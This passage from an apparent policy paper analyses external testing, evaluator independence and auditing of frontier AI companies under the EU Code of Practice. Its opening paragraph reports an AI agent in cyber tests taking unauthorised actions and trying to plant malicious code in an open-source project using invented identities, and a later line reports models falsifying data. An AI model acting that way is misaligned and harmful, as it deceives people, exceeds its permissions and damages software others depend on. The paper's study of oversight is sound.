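The paper also concentrates on leaks, misuse by evaluators and the burden on company staff, but the model itself can cause harm during a test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

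AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards for these runs. Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring. Any company that gives an evaluator a model version with few safeguards, as the Code calls for, should therefore check how the evaluator will contain it.

### Testing after release

Outside testing continues after the model is on the market. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires the company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, its reasoning traces and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants.

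Similarly safe or safer models are exempt. A company that found no evaluators before launch is not, and would still have to offer access afterwards, which limits the damage from a half-hearted search. But late testing is a poor substitute for testing before launch, especially if the company has released the parameters and can no longer withdraw them.

The Code also protects these evaluators from legal or technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a blocked account. In return, they must not:

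- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully;
- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. Under that procedure, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

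A six-week delay before disclosure is reasonable when an evaluator finds a jailbreak that the company has to fix. The delay is harder to justify when the evaluator finds only that the model is more capable than the company reported, because there is no flaw to fix and customers would benefit from knowing sooner.

### How outside findings reach the AI Office

The company must include available reports from its pre-release evaluators in the Model Report and explain why it chose those evaluators. It must describe the access and resources they received, or have them give the AI Office that information directly. It must also explain whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model.

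These rules make it harder to hide a weak evaluation. If an evaluator had only three days and no access to a version of the model without safeguards, the AI Office should be able to see that a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

A restrictive confidentiality clause could keep parts of a critical pre-release report from both the public and the AI Office. The company has to supply outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the 30-day limit on delaying publication is part of the rules for testing after release. The company must still report all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, but the AI Office might see only the company's summary instead of the evaluator's own account. Evaluators should ask for a contract that lets them share their full findings with the AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets anyway.

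### Counting back from launch

The outside evaluation is part of the full risk assessment, so the company must finish it before launch. The AI Office can allow extra time for the Model Report, but not for the testing.

A call open for 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, takes eight weeks. The timeline below assumes another five weeks for the other steps, since the Code sets no periods for them.

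| Weeks before launch | Step | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 9 | Public call for evaluators | 4 weeks |
| 9 to 7 | Selection, contracts and security checks | 2 weeks (assumed) |
| 7 to 3 | Outside testing | 4 weeks |
| 3 to 1 | Fixes and repeat tests | 2 weeks (assumed) |
| 1 to 0 | Release decision and Model Report | 1 week (assumed) |

The company therefore needs a nearly finished model seven weeks before launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during 20 business days, so evaluators may test a version quite different from the one released. The evaluators could repeat their most important tests on the final version, but only if the company reserves time.

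Anthropic's releases show how tight this schedule can be. On 9 June 2026, the company published a system card, its report on a new model's testing, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. It published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The last two came only 18 business days apart, less than the usual testing period for one model.

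Some of these models may not have needed a full outside evaluation. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, so either might qualify as similarly safe.

Fable 5.1 is a clearer case for full testing, because Anthropic describes it as advancing the frontier in several areas. It was released by about 9 September, 13 weeks after Fable 5. Under the timeline above, Anthropic would have had to open the call for Fable 5.1's evaluators around the day it launched Fable 5.

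Standing agreements with evaluators would solve much of this problem. If several organisations had already passed the security checks and signed contracts, the company could skip the first six weeks and start seven weeks before launch. Evaluators could also prepare their tests on earlier versions of the model. The testing itself is harder to shorten without losing quality.

### What outside testers have received so far

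In 2025, outside testers often had much less than 20 business days to test a model. The table combines findings from Charnock and colleagues with a Future of Life Institute comparison that was based partly on a survey of the companies.

| Company and model | Longest reported access before launch | Deepest reported access | Control over findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | An early version, through an interface | Evaluators could publish after company review |
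| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Publishing pre-release findings required OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters switched off | Google DeepMind's own experts wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators could publish after company review |

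AISI received an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, when Article 55 already applied. Unless Sonnet 4.5 counted as a similarly safe model, a week for testing was much less than the Code considers appropriate for most tests.

Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The xAI entry contradicts this, but outsiders cannot easily check xAI's answer because the company did not name its evaluators. The comparison found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

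The deepest access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI reported in this comparison would fit within AL1. Government testers have sometimes received deeper access. Ticong reports that Anthropic gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data on its filters. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences, which would have been harder after launch.

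Outsiders have sometimes reviewed a company's methods instead of testing the model. OpenAI arranged such a review for its open model gpt-oss because repeating its fine-tuning tests would have used a lot of resources. Over several weeks, reviewers saw the test results and methods and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. A review like this can be a good use of a small budget, but it would not meet Appendix 3.5 by itself, because the Code requires outsiders to conduct evaluations.

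Outside testing continued in 2026. AISI and Apollo Research both tested GPT-6 Astra, and Apollo found that it falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the card includes AISI's results for Mythos 5. But an outsider with an ordinary customer account could not reproduce some of the headline results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. This is a good reason for the Code to require special access.

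### When a government restricts access

Access can also depend on politics. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

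By 12 October the British government had announced that AISI would keep its early access. But AI minister Kanishka Narayan would not promise it would last, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The access is voluntary, so AISI had no legal right to insist on it.

The Code does not require a company to use AISI or any evaluator based in Europe. A US company that could not share an unreleased model abroad could still hire independent American evaluators and send their report to the AI Office. If it could not find any, it might try to rely on the exception for a failed search. But that exception is meant for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators, not for those that have found them but are not allowed to give them the model. The Code allows redactions in a Model Report where national security law requires them, but Appendix 3.5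 contains no similar exception for access.

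## Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator?

The Code of Practice describes a qualified evaluator in a few lines, and the AI Office has published only provisional views on how to apply them. A provider therefore has to decide for itself whether an outside evaluator is qualified and independent enough, and the AI Office may later disagree.

### The Code's criteria

Appendix 3.5 of the Code sets three conditions. The evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk and be skilled and experienced in testing models. It must have adequate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to see.

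Few organisations have expertise in both pathogens and model testing. A virology laboratory may know which steps in growing a pathogen are difficult but have no experience of getting past a model's refusals. A software firm may be good at testing models but unable to tell whether an answer about pathogens would work in practice. A joint team could provide both kinds of expertise.

How much security an evaluator needs should depend on how deep its access to the model is.

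The evaluator must also be independent. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a European Commission web page introducing the AI Office's report on the subject, describes this as freedom from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

Managerial influence is the easiest to recognise, for example when one of the provider's executives sits on the evaluator's board. Financial influence is a matter of degree. A €200,000 fee covers 5% of an evaluator's budget if that budget is €4 million, but half if it is €400,000.

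A provider could exert operational influence by choosing the evaluator's tests or cutting off its access halfway through. Some control is necessary for security, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine its independence.

Read literally, a requirement that evaluators be "free from" influence would exclude almost all of them, because they can't test an unreleased model unless the provider supplies it. The AI Office therefore has to decide how much dependence on the provider is acceptable.

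### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. It had selected 20 organisations through a public call, and experts from 19 of them took part.

According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office looked for experience in evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks, or a strong record of work on governing such evaluations. This was a sensible way to find people who understood the subject, but it also meant that some participants were commenting on criteria the Office might later apply to them.

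The Office expects evaluators to have expertise in the relevant field and the skills to assess systemic risk. The European Commission reports that workshop participants welcomed the proposal but had questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office responded at the workshop and in a report published on 21 October 2026.

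Financial independence needed clarifying because a provider can pay an evaluator a fee, give it free computing credits or invest in it, and each creates a different kind of dependence. For example, a provider that invests in an evaluator may keep its stake for years, whereas a fee ends with the contract.

The Code requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent, so great expertise should not make up for dependence on the provider. If the Office rated expertise and independence from 1 to 5 and took the average, a firm with 5 for expertise and 1 for independence would score 3, the same as a firm with 3 for both. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent expertise from offsetting a lack of independence.

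The October report gives the AI Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. It does not bind providers or the courts. A provider that hires an evaluator that is obviously weak on the Office's criteria should still expect questions about its choice.

The workshop covered only evaluators that providers hire, not the Act's scientific panel or the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations.

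### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a particular evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), it requires sufficient model access, computing power and time. At a minimum, evaluators must be able to ask the model open-ended questions. They must also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

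The conditions on independence concern four subjects:

| Subject | What AEF-1 expects |
|---|---|
| Payment | The evaluator's funding does not depend on its findings |
| Ownership and control | The provider has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| Disclosure | The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest, including a competitor's stake in it |
| Editorial control | The evaluator decides how to analyse, interpret and write up the evidence |

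SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no money for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement it used. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

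SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1. For example, it keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it has shared.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published stricter terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. The letter is separate from the AEF-1 standard, so an evaluator can follow AEF-1 without meeting these terms.

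### Gaps in AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members are less independent than they appear. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), he traces personal and financial ties between many of them, the AI industry and charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI safety. For instance, the chief executive of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI.

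People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He then criticised the standard itself in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026). The Forum has had little time to answer that article.

His clearest criticism is of the employment question on AEF-1's checklist, which is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor. Someone who left the provider last month or is discussing a job there can answer no.

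METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed Anthropic in November 2026 while one of METR's evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, so its answer did not reveal the talks. Bak-Coleman's source appears to be METR's own published disclosures, so readers could learn about the talks there.

AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which arguably covers talks about a job. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only what they are asked, so a specific question would be safer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

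A similar rule could require evaluators to disclose past jobs without shrinking the field. Many people with experience of testing advanced models gained it at AI companies, so excluding them all would make a small field smaller. For stronger conflicts, Bak-Coleman points to a rule that American heart associations use for their medical guidelines. An expert with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations. An evaluator with such a tie could likewise help build the tests but leave the conclusions to others.

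Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the provider from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in 2026. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's September letter closes part of this gap because its ban on ownership and control covers all leading AI companies, including the evaluated company's rivals.

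Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't address evaluators' hope of future access. Adan and colleagues describe the second problem more generally, saying that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could end their access, even if nobody threatens them.

A provider's choice of who gets future access can distort the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. If it kept inviting back the evaluators who found the fewest problems, those with the weakest methods would be doing most of the testing after several releases. Disclosure forms would not reveal this, but the AI Office could look for it by comparing the evaluators named in the provider's successive Model Reports.

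The examples of job talks and past employment show ties and gaps in disclosure, but they do not show that anyone altered a result. They still matter because an outsider who reads a reassuring report usually cannot check whether a conflict of interest influenced it.

### One evaluator under both sets of criteria

Harbour Lab is an invented non-profit that tests models for biological risk. A foundation pays €2.4 million of its €3 million annual budget. The foundation owns €200 million of shares in the company whose model Harbour Lab is about to test. The company pays Harbour Lab nothing and lets it write its own report, but Harbour Lab hopes the company will invite it to test the next model.

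| Question | AI Office's published criteria | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Harbour Lab have the right expertise? | It must show this | Concerns the conditions of the evaluation more than the evaluator's skill |
| Does the company control or pay it? | No, so no problem | No, so no problem |
| Do the foundation's shares matter? | Unclear, because the foundation is not the provider | Only the general duty of disclosure might apply |
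| Does the hope of future access matter? | Arguably, as operational influence | No specific condition |
| Does it control its own report? | Yes, which supports its independence | Yes, as required |

If a worrying report delayed the launch and the share price fell by 5%, the foundation's shares would lose €10 million in value, more than four times its yearly grant to Harbour Lab. Harbour Lab's staff could work this out even if the foundation never mentioned it.

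The AI Office's definition refers to the provider's influence, so on a literal reading it does not cover a foundation that only owns shares in the provider. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broader, although its checklist has no item on donors' investments. Harbour Lab could therefore fully satisfy the AI Office on financial independence and still have a potential conflict to disclose under AEF-1.

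The company can decide whether Harbour Lab has any work next year by granting or refusing future access. This looks like operational influence under the Office's definition, so Harbour Lab could lose points for it. Harbour Lab would probably pass under AEF-1, because the company does not control Harbour Lab or the current report.

Adan and colleagues' own framework supports this distinction between money and access. They treat philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controls for the funded period, because the company under evaluation can't withdraw them, and credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. They also ask whether an evaluator can continue its work across model releases and test models aggressively without risking its access to them.

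Harbour Lab could reduce both problems. It could publish the foundation's holdings next to its results, or ask the foundation to sell the shares. It could also ask the company for a contract that guarantees access to the next two models, whatever the lab finds in this one.

### Who can do the work?

Evaluators include public institutes, non-profits and commercial firms. Even the best-known ones often have ties that a provider would need to consider:

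| Organisation | Type | Relevant work | Possible limit on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Public | Tests of advanced models before and after release | Relies on voluntary access |
| METR | Non-profit | Risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon | Uses access and tokens that these companies supply |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological risk tests before release | Developers cover the costs of some assessments |
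| Transluce | Non-profit | Model evaluations and investigations of incidents | Chairs the group that wrote AEF-1 |
| Goodfire | Commercial | Assessments for OpenAI | Received an investment from Anthropic |

METR also gives the AI Office technical help. If the Office scored METR, it would have to make sure this relationship did not influence the score.

Scale, a commercial evaluator, agreed to test models for the American AI institute. The government would help create the benchmarks, Scale would run the tests, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute. In another commercial arrangement, Anthropic worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. That business seems unlikely to count as independent when it tests Anthropic's own models.

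It is unclear whether every public institute in the NAAIMES network could carry out a full evaluation alone. Adan and colleagues examined the members' documented roles in three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

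The AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators, which the European Commission describes as bringing together research institutions, businesses and public bodies to improve methods for evaluating general-purpose models. More than 70 organisations attended its first workshop in December 2024, and a second followed in April 2025.

People and organisations joined the Network by attending one of the workshops and consenting to membership, so it is not a list of approved evaluators, despite its name. A provider could use it to look for candidates, but would still have to check their expertise and independence.

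There is no reliable count of qualified evaluators, so it is hard to measure the shortage. A rough calculation gives an idea of the demand. Assume that 10 providers each release three models a year that need a full assessment, with one outside evaluation for each of the Code's four specified risks:

10 × 3 × 4 = 120 evaluations a year

At 20 business days each, 120 evaluations would take 2,400 days of testing. A team that works 220 days a year could complete 11 evaluations, so the industry would need about 11 teams testing on every working day. In practice it would need more, because teams also have to prepare tests, write reports and wait for models that arrive late.

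Eleven teams is not many for such a rich industry, but each risk would need only about three. A provider could quickly run out of options if one of the few qualified biological evaluators had a conflict of interest and another was busy. When a provider relies on the Code's exception for a failed search, the AI Office should therefore ask which risk the provider needed an evaluator for.

Demand for evaluators is also growing outside the EU. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. News From The States (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. European providers may soon compete with these programmes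 for the same experts.

### Who should pay?

The simplest arrangement is for the provider to pay, since it profits from the model and needs the test. A fixed fee agreed in advance removes any direct reward for a favourable result, but the evaluator may still hope for repeat business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies control the terms whether they pay evaluators or merely invite them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in how the market for evaluations develops.

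Philanthropic funding means evaluators aren't paid directly by the company they test. However, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. Donors may also own shares in AI companies, as Harbour Lab's foundation does.

The article proposes that AI companies pay into a shared fund instead. If ten companies contributed €2 million each, an evaluator testing one of them would receive only a tenth of its grant from that company. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and the result of its evaluation.

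Companies paying into a shared fund would still have a common interest in easy tests, so it matters who runs the fund. Tech Policy Press suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should bring together its founding members and provide the initial funding. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". That is a reason to let the industry pay into a fund but not choose which evaluators receive the money.

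Public funding removes evaluators' financial tie to the industry. But some of the pressure then comes from governments, which may cut budgets or restrict testing for political reasons, and taxpayers would bear costs that arise from private products. A compulsory levy on providers would spare taxpayers those costs. A public body would collect the levy and assign the evaluators, so a provider could not choose a lenient evaluator or punish a strict one.

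The design of an assessment matters as well as its funding. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, argues that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that matter most or protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Making the auditors more independent would not have fixed the law's narrow scope.

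The same applies to the Code. A levy could pay for an excellent biological evaluation, but it would not help if the provider gave the evaluator too little access or asked it to test the wrong thing. For a provider choosing an evaluator today, paying a modest fixed fee and guaranteeing the evaluator access and full editorial control may be better than free testing on the provider's terms.

### What accreditation would add

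Accreditation means that a recognised body checks whether a testing organisation is competent and impartial, and continues to monitor it. With accreditation, a provider would know before a launch whether an evaluator met a common standard, instead of waiting for the AI Office's reaction. Evaluators could go through one thorough review instead of proving themselves to every customer, and the body could withdraw accreditation from any evaluator that broke the rules.

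Testing laboratories in many industries can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for laboratory competence. The accreditation normally covers particular kinds of test, so a laboratory might be accredited to measure lead in water but not to test electrical equipment.

This is harder to copy for systemic risk because there are few agreed tests. An accreditation body could check an evaluator's security, finances and staff now, but it would find it much harder to judge the quality of the evaluator's test for loss of control. It could accredit evaluators separately for each risk, starting with cyber offence, where methods are more mature. Introducing a strict system too early could also shut out new evaluators and worsen the shortage.

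No established scheme appears to accredit evaluators for the Code's systemic risks. Kalkar and colleagues say accreditation in this field is still at an early stage. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™* programme certifies adherence to ethical criteria for AI, not an evaluator's ability to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

California and Connecticut have gone further. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations apply to a state agency for official designation as verifiers of AI systems. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require AI companies to use designated verifiers, so these organisations could have little work. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such organisations.

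These designations have no legal effect under the AI Act. A provider could still cite one as evidence that its evaluator is qualified, and the AI Office could learn from the states' experience.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would stop companies from choosing or directly paying the organisations that test them. But an evaluator that disagreed with the body's methods would have no other source of accreditation or funding.

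The AI Office's scoring system could be a first step towards accreditation in Europe. If the Office published its scores, providers could compare evaluators before hiring them. The Office would also need to let evaluators challenge their scores, and to update scores when an evaluator's funding or staff changed.

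## What would an audit of the company add to tests of its models?

An audit can show whether a company does what it says it does. A model test shows how one version of one model behaved, so even a perfect test cannot reveal that someone stole a copy of the model, that an incident went unreported or that the company launched the model before doing the safety checks it had promised. The Code of Practice requires companies to arrange some audit-style checks but lets their own staff do most of the work.

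### What model tests miss

Every Signatory must follow its own Safety and Security Framework. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, the company itself must check whether it has done so, at least once every 12 months after launching a model, and note each departure and the reason for it. The company must send the AI Office the Framework and any updates, but the Code's notification rule does not mention these yearly assessments. If managers launched a model before the safety team had finished a promised test, the AI Office might learn of it only by asking. An auditor could find out by comparing the launch date with the test logs.

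Model tests reveal even less about security. The Code calls for a register of every device and location that holds a copy of an unreleased model's parameters. An evaluator who sends the model questions through an interface never sees this register. An auditor could search the company's storage for copies missing from it.

Whether a company reports an incident on time depends on when it learned that its model was involved. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the Safety and Security chapter, requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement, and a death within ten. Suppose a report arrives on the fifth day, but an engineer had described the problem in an internal message two weeks earlier. The report was arguably late, but only someone with access to the company's messages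 could tell.

A company must also decide whether an event is reportable. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. An auditor could review the events a company chose not to report.

A company's public summary of its Model Report could mislead, for instance by leaving out that a reassuring result came from a very small study. An auditor who had read the full study could say whether the summary was fair.

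Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. The finding about the part can be entirely correct. They describe four ways this happens:

- **The wrong model:** evaluators test the main public model, while a special version for certain customers has weaker safeguards.
- **Later changes:** the company relaxes a filter or adds a new tool after the test.
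- **Unsafe combinations:** a model refuses harmful requests in a chat but causes harm as part of a program that chains many steps together.
- **Uneven security:** the public interface is secure, but the servers that hold the parameters are not.

The first problem already affects work on biological risk. GovAI found that evaluations have mostly focused on ordinary public releases and have less consistently covered special-access programmes for trusted users. It also found little visibility into how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying biological findings.

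### How far the Code requires an audit

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. In a large company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of research might manage it, and a chief risk officer with no role in research might monitor it. The fourth responsibility is assurance, which means giving the board evidence that the other arrangements work. The assurance must be internal "and, as appropriate, external".

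Internal assurance usually comes from an internal audit department, whose staff check other teams' work and report directly to the board. A company is presumed to have met Measure 8.1 of the Code if, among other things, it makes someone such as a head of internal audit responsible for internal assurance. That person needs the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent, and of external assurance "as appropriate". In smaller companies, the board can carry out periodic assessments itself. The presumption covers only this measure and is much weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would bring.

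Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the Code leaves each company to decide where its assurance comes from. The wording of Measure 8.1 supports this conclusion, because it lists third-party auditors among those who can take on responsibilities, but only "if available".

The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, notes similar practices in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. The checklist is a practical recommendation, so it cannot by itself turn "as appropriate" into a general duty to hire outside auditors.

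The report also applies two principles of EU law to those words. Proportionality would allow a company with one model just above the compute threshold to do less than a company with several of the most capable models. *Effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has practical effect, makes it hard to argue that external assurance is never appropriate. Measure 8.1 is therefore best read as a duty to arrange assurance, normally from inside the company. A company with very dangerous models and a small or inexperienced audit team would struggle to justify using no outsiders.

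Appendix 4.5 of the Code similarly calls for regular independent external security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate, but the company makes that judgment itself. A company that overestimates its security team is therefore less likely to ask for a review it needs. The Code requires a company to justify using no outside evaluator for its model tests, but has no matching rule for security reviewers.

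An audit that criticised the company could reach its board without reaching the AI Office, unless the Office asked for it. Assurance under Measure 8.1 goes to the board or a similar body, and the Code does not list audits of the company's risk management among the outside reports that belong in the Model Report.

Internal audits can still be useful, partly because the auditors work inside the company and can see secrets it would hesitate to show outsiders. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance (who makes decisions and who can block those decisions). Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new methods. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. A company could put its own head of audit in charge and bring in outside specialists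 for particular questions, which Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing.

A yearly audit would be too slow for some of these questions. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If an auditor visited each January and the company skipped a safety check in February, the next audit would find the problem only after about three more releases. The company could keep the yearly audit for matters that change slowly, such as the board's role, and add a short check of the records before each major launch.

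### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed much more than the Code requires. Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance.

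The hardware matters because a company could train or run a model that it never mentions to the auditors. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 90 days (about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds), they could perform

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the company's records explain 95% of this computing, the unexplained 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The gap might only reflect poor record-keeping, but the auditor could not rule out a hidden model.

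The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They differ from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose for model tests, although a higher assurance level requires deeper access.

| Level | Time | Access | What it could find | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in policies | Possible, with early pilots complete |
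| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff from several departments | Careless practices, selective reporting of test results | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
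| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Determined and well-funded deception | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. It considers AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible, so the 2027 dates are hopes that depend on investment.

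An AAL-1 audit would do little about most of the gaps in model testing, because auditors at that level largely trust what the company tells them and cannot detect where its practice differs from its documents. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could check whether the company followed its own release procedure.

Even at AAL-2, the auditor sees only a sample. Suppose a company made 40 release decisions in a year, counting small updates, and skipped a required safety check in two of them. An auditor who picks 10 decisions at random finds at least one of the two with a probability of

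1 − (30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 44%

With 20 decisions, the chance rises to about 76%. If the company picks the sample, it can leave out the two bad decisions, so the calculation no longer applies. An audit report should therefore state how many records the auditor checked and who chose them.

The cost seems manageable for large companies. The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Demands on staff time and the risk of leaks may worry companies more than the fee. The paper suggests limiting leaks by splitting sensitive material among auditors and giving them company-controlled devices.

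Auditors' independence is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Auditors specialising in the most advanced models would face the same danger, because so few providers have systemic-risk duties. A specialist firm with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left. The paper proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before auditors take jobs in the industry, and a public-interest body to supervise the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

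The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could gain work from an auditing regime. This is a reason to treat the cost and feasibility estimates with some caution, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The proposal also focuses on companies that keep their models' parameters private. Much of it would not suit a provider of open models, since outsiders can already examine the parameters and the provider can't control what others do with them. An audit could still check how such a provider tested the model and decided to release it.

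### The industry's narrower view

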